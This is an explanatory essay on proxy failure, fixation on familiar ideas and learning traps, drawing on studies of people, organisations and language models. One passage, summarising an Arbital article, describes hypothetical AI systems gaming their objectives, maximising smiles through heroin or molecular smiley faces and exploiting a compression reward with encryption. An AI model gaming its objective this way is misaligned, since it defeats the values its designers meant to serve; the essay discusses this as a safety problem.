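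The model also covers cases that involve neither payment nor confusion. The Virginia opossum often gives birth to more young than it has teats. In 1920 a zoologist reported watching 18 newborns compete for 13 teats. Because the slowest die, natural selection favours newborns with exceptionally strong forearms. John and colleagues suggest that an otherwise weak newborn that has put its energy into its forearms can beat a healthier, more evenly developed one to a teat.

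They explain addiction in a similar way. The brain uses dopamine, a chemical messenger, as one of its proxies for the value of an action. Many addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, so the brain strengthens the habit of taking them even when the drugs damage the person's health. Other activities come to seem less valuable.

In one of the 20 commentaries published with the article, the evolutionary biologist Peter Nonacs argued that the opossum case isn't a failure. A newborn that wins a teat but dies before it can breed leaves no descendants, so selection should balance strong forearms against later survival, and that balance is also in the mother's interest. He made the same objection about peahens that choose mates with large, bright tails. Such a tail may be bad for a male's health, but it is a good proxy if the peahen's goal is to have grandchildren, because attractive sons will give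 her more of them.

In another commentary, Tuomas Pernu asked who decides what counts as a goal. An addict's drug use is a failure from the whole person's point of view, but the dopamine system is working as it should.

John and colleagues replied that whether a proxy fails always depends on the goal considered, and that no single goal is the correct one. A large tail may help each peacock win mates while making the whole population less likely to survive. Newborn marsupials compete for teats by their speed relative to one another, so they would all save energy and be better off if they all had weaker forearms.

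This reply answers the objection but makes the theory less informative. If the same tail is a success for one goal and a failure for another, we learn little from calling it a proxy failure until someone justifies the choice of goal. The objection is much weaker in Hanoi, where the government had announced what it wanted. The model is therefore more useful for institutions with a stated purpose than for evolution, where a biologist has to choose the goal.

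The reply also separates two ways a proxy can fail. A step counter that ignores swimming is a poor measure of exercise from the start, which John and colleagues would call an *open* failure. If people start attaching their step counters to their dogs, the measure gets worse because people are pursuing it, which is a *closed* failure. The difference affects what to do, because relying more heavily on the proxy may still help in an open failure but tends to make a closed one worse.

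### When a metric changes what someone wants

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term *value capture* for cases where someone with rich and subtle values encounters a simplified version of them, usually in numbers, and lets the simplified version take over. For example, a woman who takes up walking for her health may come to care mainly about her step count. Nguyen objects that the metric distorts her values.

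In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases but doubts that distortion fully explains it. Every proxy leaves something out, but a simplified value could still be worth having if it led to better decisions. Neth therefore asks when maximising a proxy makes the outcome worse.

One of Neth's examples is a university department that measures its research by the number of papers it publishes. At first, trying to publish more produces more good research. But time is limited, and the hours needed to make a paper original could go into writing another one. If the department cares only about the count, it will eventually publish many versions of the same paper. The department ends up worse off than when it started if its research used to have some originality and no number of extra papers could make up for losing it. Neth calls this condition *Actual Balance*.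 Without it, the department might gain from maximising its count, even though the count distorts its values.

Neth's argument is about where maximisation ends up, so it allows for improvements along the way. One of his remedies is to pursue the proxy while things seem to be getting better overall, and to stop when they start getting worse. This requires only a sense of whether things are improving, not a precise measure of the goal. Value capture could take away that sense. If the walker has come to judge her health by her step count, she won't notice her health declining while the count rises. So even someone who cares only about outcomes has a reason to worry about distorted values.

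If the step count has completely replaced health among the things she wants, she may not be making a mistake, because she has a new goal and is pursuing it well. George Ainslie, another commentator on John and colleagues, suggests a test. He would call an addictive proxy a "hijacker" if the preference it produces is only temporary, and reserves the word "goal" for an objective that survives temporary preferences. The step count hasn't become the walker's goal if she regularly regrets her evening laps of the kitchen the next morning, but it probably has if she remains happy with them for years. However, thorough value capture could also leave someone happy for years, so Ainslie's test may miss the cases that would concern Nguyen most.

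### Do people lose track of their own plans?

Yudkowsky trusts people to keep track of plans they devised themselves. Anna Salamon is less optimistic about individuals in her essay *Humans are not automatically strategic*. She opens with a man who wants only to be the best comedian ever and prepares by watching reruns of the cartoon *Garfield and Friends*.

Salamon writes that people don't automatically ask themselves what they are trying to achieve or how they could tell if they had achieved it. They also don't automatically find out how others have reached the same goal or systematically test unfamiliar methods. Mostly, she writes, they act from habit or impulse, or remember their goal and choose an action that feels associated with it. She argues that this happens because most possible actions are ineffective and nothing has trained people to find the few that work. Even when people can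 see what would help, this doesn't automatically change what they feel like doing.

Much of this is about narrow search. Salamon mentions people who type for hours every day with two fingers and never try a typing tutor. They know why they are typing but haven't looked for a better way to do it. Yudkowsky could accept all of that. The two essays conflict only over whether people acting on their own lose sight of what they want.

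The experiments on surrogation give Salamon some support. Managers acted as though a measure were the objective even when nobody was paying them to, so people can make this mistake without incentives. If keeping the objective in mind takes extra effort, it also makes sense that people often don't.

But those managers were dealing with a company's measures, and Yudkowsky makes an exception for methods that come from someone else. He gives the example of a swordsman who learnt from a teacher and doesn't understand why he should parry at one moment and spring at another, so he may not notice when the usual move won't work. The finding that managers surrogate less when they have chosen the strategy also fits Yudkowsky's view that people keep better track of their own plans. The finding on deliberation fits less well, because if people keep track of their plans by understanding the reasons for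 them, discussing those reasons should have helped too.

Addiction doesn't settle the disagreement. It happens within one person, but many addicts still know exactly what their goal is, even though they keep acting against it.

A better test would follow people who had devised a measure for their own goal. Researchers could recruit language learners who want to talk with relatives, ask half of them to invent their own way of tracking progress, and give the other half an app with a streak. Several months later, they could offer everyone an hour with a native speaker, but accepting would set back their numbers. Yudkowsky's view predicts that the learners who invented their own measure would be more willing to accept. If they were just as reluctant as the others, that would support Salamon's view.

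## How options come to mind and how the first one blocks the rest

If someone offers a language learner an hour with a native speaker, her answer shows what she cares about, because she only has to accept or refuse. In everyday life, she has to think of the idea herself, and if she doesn't, it won't matter how well she would have judged it. Psychologists call this earlier step *option generation*. They have found that people tend to think first of options that have usually been good, and that a familiar idea can then keep a better one from occurring to them.

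### Liked options come to mind first

Someone deciding what to cook tonight could make thousands of dishes but will think of perhaps three. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021) propose that people use one kind of value to think of options and another to choose between them. The researchers call the first kind "cached" value, the term Yudkowsky used for the shopper's stored subgoals. It is an average of how good a dish has been in the past, which takes almost no effort to look up but ignores tonight's circumstances. The cook works out the second kind on the spot, judging how well each dish that came to mind suits the evening. If the guest is a vegetarian, for instance, steak would be a bad choice however good it usually is.

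The researchers tested the idea in nine experiments with 3,972 people in the United States. In one, they asked participants to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and needed to avoid seeds, moist foods and anything that took much chewing. Participants had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. They then listed every dish that had come to mind, including any they had rejected at once, and rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it in general and how good it would be that night. Among the 185 people analysed, the two ratings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.07), so the researchers could separate how each was associated with a dish coming to mind.

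Of the dishes people thought of, 66% were above the midpoint for general liking and 13% were below it. For that night, only 49% were above the midpoint and 33% were below. Of the dishes they chose, 85% were above the midpoint for that night and only 3% were below. People had thought of many dishes that they generally liked but that didn't suit that night, and then rejected them.

This process corrects the mistake of thinking of a bad option, but not the mistake of overlooking a good one. If a favourite steak comes to mind but needs too much chewing, the cook can reject it after a second's thought. A plain omelette might suit the doctor's rules, but a cook who finds omelettes dull may never think of one, so she never compares it with the other options, even though it would have been the best choice. The filter therefore excludes options that are usually poor but happen to be good here. The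 cook's criterion is sound, but she has no sign that an option is missing.

In a follow-up with 105 people, how much people generally liked a dish predicted whether it came to mind almost three times as strongly as how often they ate it. This counts against the alternative explanation that people simply think of what they eat most often. But in all these dinner studies, the researchers couldn't know which dishes each person could have thought of but didn't, so they had to estimate the chance that a dish would come to mind.

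They avoided that problem by using the months of the year. Participants first learnt that each month was worth between 1 and 12 points, assigned at random. Then they had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet (the best answer is May). The researchers stressed to participants that the points had no bearing on this task. Even so, months that had been worth more were slightly more likely to come to mind. In the first version of the experiment, each extra point raised the odds by about 3%, so by that estimate the odds were about 40% higher for a 12-point month than for a 1-point month. Among the months that came to mind, points had no detectable effect on which one people chose. The effect on what came to mind was small, but participants had only just learnt these values, whereas they had developed their tastes in food over a lifetime.

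People also find it hard to reverse the filter. When Morris and colleagues asked people which meal they would *least* want someone to cook for them, meals they liked still came to mind, over six times as often as disliked meals did for people asked which meal they would *most* want. Some of the difference may arise because people know more dishes they like than dislike. A version using months of the year avoids that problem and found a difference in the same direction, but the researchers regard it as preliminary because only one of its two batches of data gave a significant result.

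A filter that loses good options can still be worth having. Morris and colleagues simulated an agent with 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Working out how good an action would be in the current situation takes one unit, and performing an action takes 25. An agent that evaluates everything can perform the best action once. An agent that relies only on cached values can act 41 times, but it often chooses badly. If the agent instead evaluates the *K* actions with the highest cached values before each choice, the number of times it can act is

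$$\frac{1025}{25 + K}$$

When cached values were an imperfect guide to the situation, the best *K* was between 2 and 12, depending on how imperfect they were. Choosing the shortlist at random was much worse.

Suppose that the two kinds of value have a correlation of 0.5 and that both follow a bell curve, as they do in the simulation. A shortlist of 12 then includes the best of the 1,000 actions a little under a quarter of the time. But the best action on the shortlist averages about 2.7 standard deviations better than a typical action, compared with 3.2 for the best of all 1,000. The agent evaluates only 12 actions to find it. The loss is much larger when one unusual option is far better than the rest, as the exchange with the colleague from Madrid was for the language learner.

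### Guessing what another agent will do

People also have to imagine the options open to others, as when a manager wonders what staff might do to earn a bonus. *Missing the weird alternative*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI safety, suggests that people's own preferences limit this search too. It discusses proposals for what an artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, should try to maximise.

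Someone might propose that the machine should produce as many smiles as possible, on the grounds that it would do this by making people happy. But regular doses of heroin would produce more smiles than ordinary happiness. Turning all the matter within reach into tiny molecular smiley faces would produce more still. Let *U* be the proposed measure, *V* what people really value, $\pi_1$ the plan the proposer has in mind and $\pi_0$ the strange alternative. The proposal goes wrong when

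$$U(\pi_0) > U(\pi_1) \quad\text{but}\quad V(\pi_0) < V(\pi_1)$$

because a machine that maximises *U* will prefer $\pi_0$.

Arbital describes two proposals that critics have faulted in this way. J. Storrs Hall suggested in *Beyond AI* that designers could use pictures of smiling faces to teach a machine which outcomes are good. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2009 that machines should maximise their gains in compressing what they observe, which he claimed would motivate art and science. Yudkowsky objected that a machine could get the same reward by building devices that encrypted a string of ones or zeros and then revealed the key. The data would look random until the key made it trivial to compress.

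Why would intelligent people miss such alternatives? Arbital's explanations include the following:

- People search only among plans they would like. Someone trying to open a stuck jar doesn't think of dynamite.
- People search only among normal plans. Experience suggests that tiny molecular objects rarely solve a problem, so nobody looks there.
- People stop at "helpful" without asking what would be best. They see that making people happy would produce more smiles than doing nothing, and conclude that the machine would do it. But a maximiser would do it only if no other plan produced more smiles.

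Arbital notes that chess players can find their opponents' best moves, which seems to contradict the idea that people search only among plans they like. It answers that taking another agent's perspective may require a deliberate step, which someone who feels warmly towards an AI may fail to take. People may also be better at imagining some foreign goals than others. They can easily picture an opponent who wants to win or a machine that hates them, but they may struggle to picture one that wants molecular smiley faces, because our ancestors never had to deal with anyone who had such a goal.

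Arbital reports that people often resist when someone points out an alternative they missed, which suggests that they hadn't merely overlooked it. It compares them to an employee who tells the boss that a pay rise would make the project more efficient. The employee already wants the pay rise and is looking for reasons it would serve the boss's goal, so he doesn't want to hear about plans that would serve that goal better.

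All of this is conjecture. Arbital calls it "psychologizing" and reports no experiments. The study of least-wanted meals lends some indirect support to the idea that people struggle to search for things they dislike, but its participants were consulting their own tastes, not another agent's. Researchers could test the explanations by asking people how a machine might produce as many smiles as possible. If people search only among plans they like, they should miss both the heroin and the molecular faces. If they search only among normal plans, they should think of drugs but not of the faces. If they stop at the first helpful plan, asking "What would produce even more?" should be enough to restart their search.

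### A familiar method hides a better one

An idea that has already come to mind can make others harder to think of. People trying to name American states recall fewer of them if someone reads out a few as examples. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) suggests that something similar happens when people solve problems.

The classic demonstration is from 1942. The psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people puzzles about measuring water, such as getting exactly 100 units with jars that hold 21, 127 and 3. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off enough to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice:

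$$127 - 21 - 3 - 3 = 100$$

The same recipe solved several more puzzles, including one that also had a quicker solution. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, the recipe works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but so does 23 − 3. Most people kept using the recipe. Luchins then gave them a puzzle that the recipe couldn't solve. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the recipe gives 42, whereas 28 − 3 gives the right answer. Many people said the puzzle was impossible, although a group who hadn't done the earlier ones solved it quickly.

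Psychologists call this the *Einstellung effect*, from a German word for a mental set or attitude. Using the long recipe when it still works may be reasonable, because looking for a shortcut also takes effort, but calling an easy puzzle impossible is harder to defend.

Bilalić and colleagues tested whether experts make the same mistake in their own field. They showed strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was a five-move "smothered mate", a pattern all good players know, in which a knight attacks a king trapped by its own pieces. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. They asked the players to think aloud while looking for the shortest solution. All the players soon saw the smothered mate and said they were looking for something shorter. Those who didn't find it then saw the same position with one piece moved so that the smothered mate no longer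 worked, and they all found the three-move solution.

| Players | Standard deviations above the average player | Found the short mate with the familiar one present | Found the short mate with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
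| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

With the familiar mate present, Masters did about as well as Class B players did without it. Bilalić and colleagues conclude from such comparisons that the familiar idea reduced experts to the level of players about three standard deviations weaker, who would have almost no chance of beating them in a game. The figure is approximate because nobody can score below zero, so the matching scores of Candidate Masters and Class C players don't show exactly how large the gap was. But the researchers report similar differences with other positions, including when they asked for the best move instead of the shortest mate.

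The familiar idea also kept slowing experts down after the position was altered. Experts who had first struggled with the original position took 78 seconds to solve the altered one, while equally strong players who had not seen the original took 37 seconds.

To find out why, the researchers tracked the eyes of more Candidate Masters. As before, none of those shown the original position found the shorter mate, and all of those shown the altered one did. The first group said they had looked for alternatives after spotting the smothered mate, but they kept looking back at the squares involved in it and spent little time on those that mattered for the shorter mate. Bilalić and colleagues think that recognising a familiar situation directs people's attention to whatever fits the familiar response, which makes that response seem even more appropriate, while people believe they are keeping an open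 mind.

These players knew that the five-move mate might not be the answer and were trying to improve on it, so they weren't satisficing. Their standard and motivation were high enough, but they needed to look at another part of the board, which they thought they were already doing.

### A workable idea blocks more than a bad one

The smothered mate was a good plan because it won the game. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) examines what happens when the familiar idea is bad. In the study, 17 expert and 17 novice players had up to three minutes to find White's best move in each of several positions. Four of these contained a tempting check that looked like the start of a well-known checkmate, but Black's defenders made the mate impossible. The check was still a good move in one of the four, though not the best, and it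 was a blunder in the other three.

When the check was good but not the best move, 8 of the 17 experts and 8 of the 17 novices chose it. When it was a blunder, no expert chose it and most novices avoided it too. Players who chose the good check kept looking at that corner of the board until they answered. The nine experts who found the best move gradually looked elsewhere, and both groups did the same when the check was a blunder.

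The players' accounts help explain the difference. Of the 16 who chose the good check, two experts and four novices hadn't ruled out that it led to checkmate. The others mostly thought it improved White's position, which was true. The nine experts who found the best move said they had ruled out the checkmate and then looked at the rest of the board. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that seeing a blunder fail gives players a reason to look for something else, whereas a decent move doesn't.

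The contrast would be more convincing if the familiar move had been good in more than one position. Every player also saw that position before the three with blunders, so some may have learnt to distrust tempting checks in the corner. Still, the explanation fits the earlier chess results, in which a winning plan stopped Candidate Masters from finding a faster one.

It fits Luchins's last puzzle less well. The recipe failed there, and many people still couldn't find the subtraction. Bilalić and colleagues also mention research on puzzles that require a new way of seeing the problem, where people keep trying a method that has repeatedly failed. Perhaps failure helps only when people have other options to consider. A chess expert who sees that an attack doesn't work has many other moves to examine and years of practice at doing so, whereas Luchins's participants had just learned from several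 puzzles that there was one way to solve them.

An app that teaches the language learner a little Spanish may therefore be a greater obstacle than one that teaches her none. If she had learnt nothing, she would probably have looked for another method within weeks, but because she learns a few words each month, nothing prompts her to look.

Making a plan can have a similar effect. In 2012 the psychologists E. J. Masicampo and Roy Baumeister reported that people who had made a specific plan for a goal could miss other opportunities to reach it. A learner who has decided to practise on her phone at eleven every night may be less likely to notice that her colleague is free to practise with her at lunch. Specific plans often help people do what they intended, so this drawback alone is not a reason to avoid them.

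### In defence of the first idea

Researchers designed these puzzles and chess positions so that the familiar idea would be second best. The results show how strongly a familiar idea can block a better one, but not how often this happens in ordinary chess games or everyday life.

There is evidence that first ideas are often good. In 2003 Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab described a rule they called "take the first", in which an experienced person chooses one of the first options that come to mind instead of generating as many as possible. They studied handball players, who watched scenes from matches and named what the player with the ball could do next. The players' first options were better, on average, than their later ones. If each new idea tends to be worse than the one before, a player who keeps adding them mostly has more chances to choose badly, and in handball he also loses time.

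We would expect this if cached values determine what comes to mind. A player who has seen thousands of attacks has good cached values for passes and shots, and most attacks resemble earlier ones. But the finding compares only the options that players named, so it leaves out any better pass that none of them thought of. "Take the first" and the Einstellung effect are therefore compatible, because the first idea can be the best one named even when a better option was available.

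It is less clear whether experience makes fixation worse. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experts as particularly susceptible, because deep knowledge makes their way of thinking about a subject more stable. It also cites research in which product developers who had seen examples of existing products came up with fewer and less novel ideas. In chess, however, half of the International Masters found the shorter mate, compared with none of the Candidate Masters. All of these players knew the smothered mate, so greater skill seems to have helped the International Masters look beyond it. A beginner who has never seen a smothered mate can't fixate on one, but is also unlikely to find the shorter mate.

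### Familiar answers in language models

Large language models are programs trained to predict text and used to answer questions and carry out tasks. Researchers have applied the term "Einstellung" to several kinds of errors these models make, some of which resemble those in Luchins's experiment more than others. These studies cover how a trained model responds to a prompt, not how training narrows what a model tries.

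In an early example, *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, on 494 puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*. Contestants sort 16 clues into four groups of four, and the clues include deliberate red herrings. In one puzzle, "Churchill", "Marx" and "Castro" look like a group of historical figures but belong to three different groups. GPT-4 solved at most 7 of the puzzles, while the show's contestants had solved 285.

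To test how much the red herrings mattered, the researchers randomly swapped groups between puzzles, which removed most of the planned confusions. GPT-4 then solved between 55 and 68 puzzles, depending on how many worked examples it received. It solved between 279 and 471 in a set with no red herrings, built from a dictionary database. The swapped puzzles are the fairer comparison because they contain the same obscure British groups as the originals, whereas the dictionary puzzles use simpler connections. Red herrings made the task harder, but GPT-4 still failed at least 86% of the swapped puzzles, so much of its difficulty had another cause. These results come from a 2023 model, so they are weak evidence of what later models can do.

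*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) came closer to Luchins's design. It used sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where a solver can ignore the 7 on both sides and add 5 and 9, and sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, which have no such shortcut. If models form mental sets, they should solve the shortcut problems less efficiently after working through those without a shortcut. The researchers tested GPT-4o and two versions of Llama on six problems of each kind and concluded that the results reflected mental sets.

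The data don't support this conclusion. Whenever a model solved any of the shortcut problems, it took the same number of steps whether or not it had seen the longer problems first. The number rose from one to three only when the researchers told the model to reason step by step, and following that instruction isn't a mental set. Seeing the longer problems first usually didn't lower accuracy on the shortcut problems either. Without the step-by-step instruction, GPT-4o's score rose from two out of six to four.

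The published answer list also has three errors, two among the six shortcut problems and one among the six longer ones. For example, it gives 15 for 14 + 5 + 3 = ? + 3, but the correct answer is 19. If the researchers marked the models against this list, a perfect model would have scored four out of six on the shortcut problems and five out of six on the longer ones. No model scored higher, and GPT-4o got both of these scores when it reasoned step by step, so it may have solved every problem correctly.

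Riddles provide better evidence. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. One original asks how a cowboy could arrive in town on Friday, stay three days and still leave on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so no trick is needed to explain it. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered each question ten times.

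| | Real riddles answered correctly | Altered riddles answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In about 91% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models invented a trick where none was needed. The researchers also tested how well each model had memorised the originals by giving it the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This closely resembles the chess result, where a well-known solution kept players from seeing another that they could otherwise have found.

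The comparison with people is less informative because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle, and those people are the most likely to give the familiar answer to an altered version. The models also had little chance to revise their first answer, since they ran without the extended reasoning that many current models can do, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Some models made the mistake more often than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro took most of the altered riddles literally, while each of the other eight answered as if there were a trick more than a third of the time.

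A familiar answer could do more harm in medicine. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions for *MedEinst*. One description in each pair is a typical case of a disease. The other keeps most of the details but replaces the deciding evidence, so that the correct diagnosis is a similar disease. They count an error only when a model diagnoses the typical case correctly and then gives the same diagnosis for the altered one. They report that leading models did well on the typical cases but often made this error. GPT-5 had missed the key evidence altogether in over 35% of the errors they examined from it.

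GPT-5 was also one of three models the researchers used to check the altered cases when building the test. They included a case only if at least two of the three agreed that it pointed to the new diagnosis. Models may therefore be better at recognising the right diagnosis when someone proposes it than at coming up with it themselves, much as the chess players had no trouble with the shorter mate once the familiar one was gone. The test wasn't designed to establish this, and GPT-5 may have disagreed with the new diagnosis in some of the cases it later got wrong.

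On open-ended tasks, a model can keep producing the same sort of idea even though there is no single right answer to block. *IDEAFix* (2026) cites emerging evidence that language models produce too many conventional ideas, and that this tendency grows as tasks become more complex. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity* suggests that this happens because a model predicts each piece of text from everything before it, so its first idea becomes part of the input for its second. This explanation is an analogy with human association, and testing it would require varying the first idea and measuring what followed.

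Models that use software tools can also get stuck in a routine. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave four models three interchangeable groups of simulated scheduling tools, only one of which worked reliably at any time. The reliable group changed without warning during a 90-turn session, and the models could discover this only from failed calls. GPT-5.5 used an unvarying set of tool groups in just 9% of the periods after a possible change, while the other three models did this much more often.

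GPT-5.5 didn't adapt by identifying the new reliable group and switching to it. It usually called that group along with one or two others, which got the task done but wasted calls. Ye's main measure penalises this. If $s_k$ is the share of calls that go to the reliable group in period *k*, the score is

$$\Phi = \prod_k s_k$$

An agent that always divides its calls equally between the reliable group and one other would score 0.125 over three periods. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.14.

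Ye then told the models to reuse whichever tool had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's average rose to 0.86. The instruction also affected how often each model left out the reliable group altogether when that group was one that had never been reliable before:

| Model | Left out the reliable group, no instruction | Left out the reliable group, with instruction |
|---|---|---|
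| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61% | 52% |

Each model had only eight runs under the new instruction, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The models also had a full list of tools throughout, so none had to come up with an alternative. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro could evidently switch when told to, and had lacked only a rule for when to switch. The other two still often kept calling tools that had stopped working, even with the rule and the list.

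## How learning from results locks in a familiar method

Two of the models in Ye's test kept calling tools that had stopped working, so they would have done better by paying more attention to their results. But an agent can consider every result, draw sensible conclusions and still settle on an inferior method. It learns only about the methods it tries, and a poor early result can stop it from ever trying a good method again.

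### One bad result can end the search

Denrell and March (2001) called this the *hot stove effect* in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided all stove lids, even cold ones.

Suppose that a familiar method always pays 5. A new method pays 11 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, so its average is

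$$0.6 \times 11 + 0.4 \times 1 = 7$$

An agent that doesn't know this tries the new method once, and from then on uses whichever method has the higher average so far. In 40% of cases, the first try yields 1, so the agent goes back to the familiar method. It then collects no more results from the new method, so the new method's recorded average stays at 1 forever.

The agent may still drop the new method after a lucky start. If the method yields 11 points and then 1 point twice, its average falls to 4.33 and the agent abandons it. Across all possible sequences of results, the agent eventually abandons the new method about 55% of the time, even though it is better, assuming the agent sticks with it when the averages tie. Each later use of the familiar method earns the agent 2 points less on average than the new method would.

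The opposite mistake, overrating a new method, corrects itself. Suppose the new method pays 11 only a fifth of the time and averages 3, so the agent should avoid it. An agent that gets 11 on its first try will keep using the method, but the average payoff it has seen will drift down towards 3, and the agent will go back to the familiar method once that average falls below 5.

Similarly, a language learner who tries one conversation with her colleague when he is tired might decide that exchanges don't work for her. She would have to try again to find out she was wrong, but her first impression gives her no reason to.

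This can make people look more cautious than they are. As *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* explains, a risky option produces very poor results more often than a safe one with the same average. Someone who doesn't mind risk may therefore give up on starting companies after one painful failure and take a salaried job, while a luckier founder carries on.

### Sound reasoning from a lopsided sample

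An agent can underestimate an option without abandoning it completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considered a learner who samples an option less after a poor start. The payoffs follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner observes two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The learner then estimates the option's value by averaging all the observed payoffs.

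These final averages are too low about 59% of the time, and their mean is −0.141. Two equal and opposite starts show why. If the first two payoffs average 1, the ten new ones dilute them, and the final average is expected to be

$$\frac{2 + 0}{12} = \frac{1}{6}$$

If the first two average −1, there is only one new payoff to dilute them:

$$\frac{-2 + 0}{3} = -\frac{2}{3}$$

Good and bad starts are equally likely, but the bad ones have more influence on the final estimate. The bias would reverse for a buyer who kept checking deliveries only from suppliers whose first delivery was poor.

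A learner can allow for small samples by using Bayes' rule, which weighs new evidence against prior expectations. Denrell proved that the beliefs of such learners are correct on average, but most of the learners still underestimate the option. In one simulation with noisier payoffs, 57.7% of them believed that the option was worse than average, although they all knew that only half of such options are. The pessimists had less evidence, so their beliefs stayed closer to the starting point, and a smaller number of optimists with stronger beliefs balanced them out. Even perfect reasoning therefore doesn't ensure that a typical learner gives a good option another chance.

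In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of persistence in people. Participants saw 12 coloured balls drawn from one bag and 4 from another bag with identical contents. This led them to associate the bag they saw more often with the more common colour. They then drew 84 balls from whichever bags they liked.

In an experiment with 300 people, one colour of ball won 10 points and the other won nothing, and the false belief that the bags differed largely faded. In another experiment, with 301 people, one colour lost 10 points. The false belief disappeared when three quarters of the balls caused a loss, but when only a quarter did, participants still believed at the end that the bags differed by about 7 percentage points. People have little reason to check the other bag when their favourite rarely causes a loss, much as a decent chess move kept players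 from finding a better one.

Losses may make false beliefs more persistent, but these experiments are weak evidence of that. When wins were frequent, participants' final estimates differed by 4 points, which chance could explain. But 4 points is not much less than 7, and one result can be statistically significant and another not, even when there is no real difference between them.

Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, because an agent that reacts weakly to one bad result is more likely to try again. This fits the simulations in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, where learners wrongly avoided a risky option mainly when they weighted recent results heavily or nearly always chose the option that looked best.

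Patience also means losing more when the new method is worse. In the example above, an agent that tried the new method five times before comparing averages would reject it at that point in only 9% of cases. But if the new method were the one that averages 3, the agent would lose 10 points on average over those five tries. Denrell and March make the same point about slow learning in general, which also keeps agents using poor options.

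### Practice makes the old method harder to leave

An agent can reject a better method even without bad luck. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, observed that organisations learn which procedure to use while also getting better at the ones they already use. When a firm that has used one software package for years tries a new one, it compares a package it uses well with one it uses clumsily. They call it a *competency trap* when good results with an inferior procedure keep an organisation from practising a superior one enough to make it worth using.

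Suppose the old procedure yields 8 points per use and can't improve. The new one yields 4 points at first and 1 more with each use, up to 12. Over the first four uses, the firm earns 10 fewer points than it would have with the old procedure. It makes up the shortfall by the ninth use and earns 4 extra points each time after that. If it compares the two after a single trial, it will go back to the old procedure, because the trial accurately measures its present skill but not what it could achieve with practice.

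Levitt and March expect traps to do the most harm when newer procedures are better than older ones, as often happens while a technology is developing. But a very large improvement is likely to displace the old procedure anyway. Getting better at the new procedure quickly makes a firm more likely to escape, while deciding quickly between procedures makes it more likely to be trapped.

They give the standard typewriter keyboard as an example, but the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that there was little good evidence that its best-known rival was better. To show that someone is in a competency trap, we need to know how well the alternative would work after practice, and people who never switched can't tell us.

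Success can also reinforce a procedure that had little to do with it. Levitt and March observe that in very good times, only an exceptionally bad routine leads to failure. The organisation then becomes committed to whichever routines it happened to be using.

### Exploration and exploitation

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, described the general problem as how to divide effort between *exploration*, which includes search, experiment and play, and *exploitation*, which includes refining and carrying out what already works. An organisation that only explores collects half-developed ideas and never gets good at anything, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a merely adequate method.

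March argued that learning from results tends to favour exploitation. When a company tries to improve an existing product, it usually learns quickly and clearly whether the change worked. Basic research may take years to pay off, and the benefit may go to another department or firm. Each success with the familiar activity also makes the organisation better at it, which makes further success more likely.

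He illustrated the value of slow learning with a simulated organisation of 50 people who hold beliefs about 30 yes-or-no facts, which none of them can check directly. The organisation also has official beliefs, which he called its code. Members gradually adopt the code, while the code gradually shifts towards the majority view of the members whose beliefs are more accurate than it is. Eventually everyone agrees, and learning stops whether or not their beliefs are right.

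The organisation's knowledge ended up highest when members adopted the code slowly and the code adapted to their beliefs quickly. When members conformed quickly, they lost correct beliefs before the code had incorporated them. A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. Before everyone agreed, the slow learners contributed most of the benefit of this mixture, but the fast learners gained most of the knowledge. Members therefore had no personal reason to learn slowly, even though the organisation benefited when some did.

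The model leaves out direct experience of the world, which might correct a shared mistake. It explains how a group can lose a good idea by agreeing too soon, but a real company can't use it to decide how much disagreement to preserve.

### When the best action is rare

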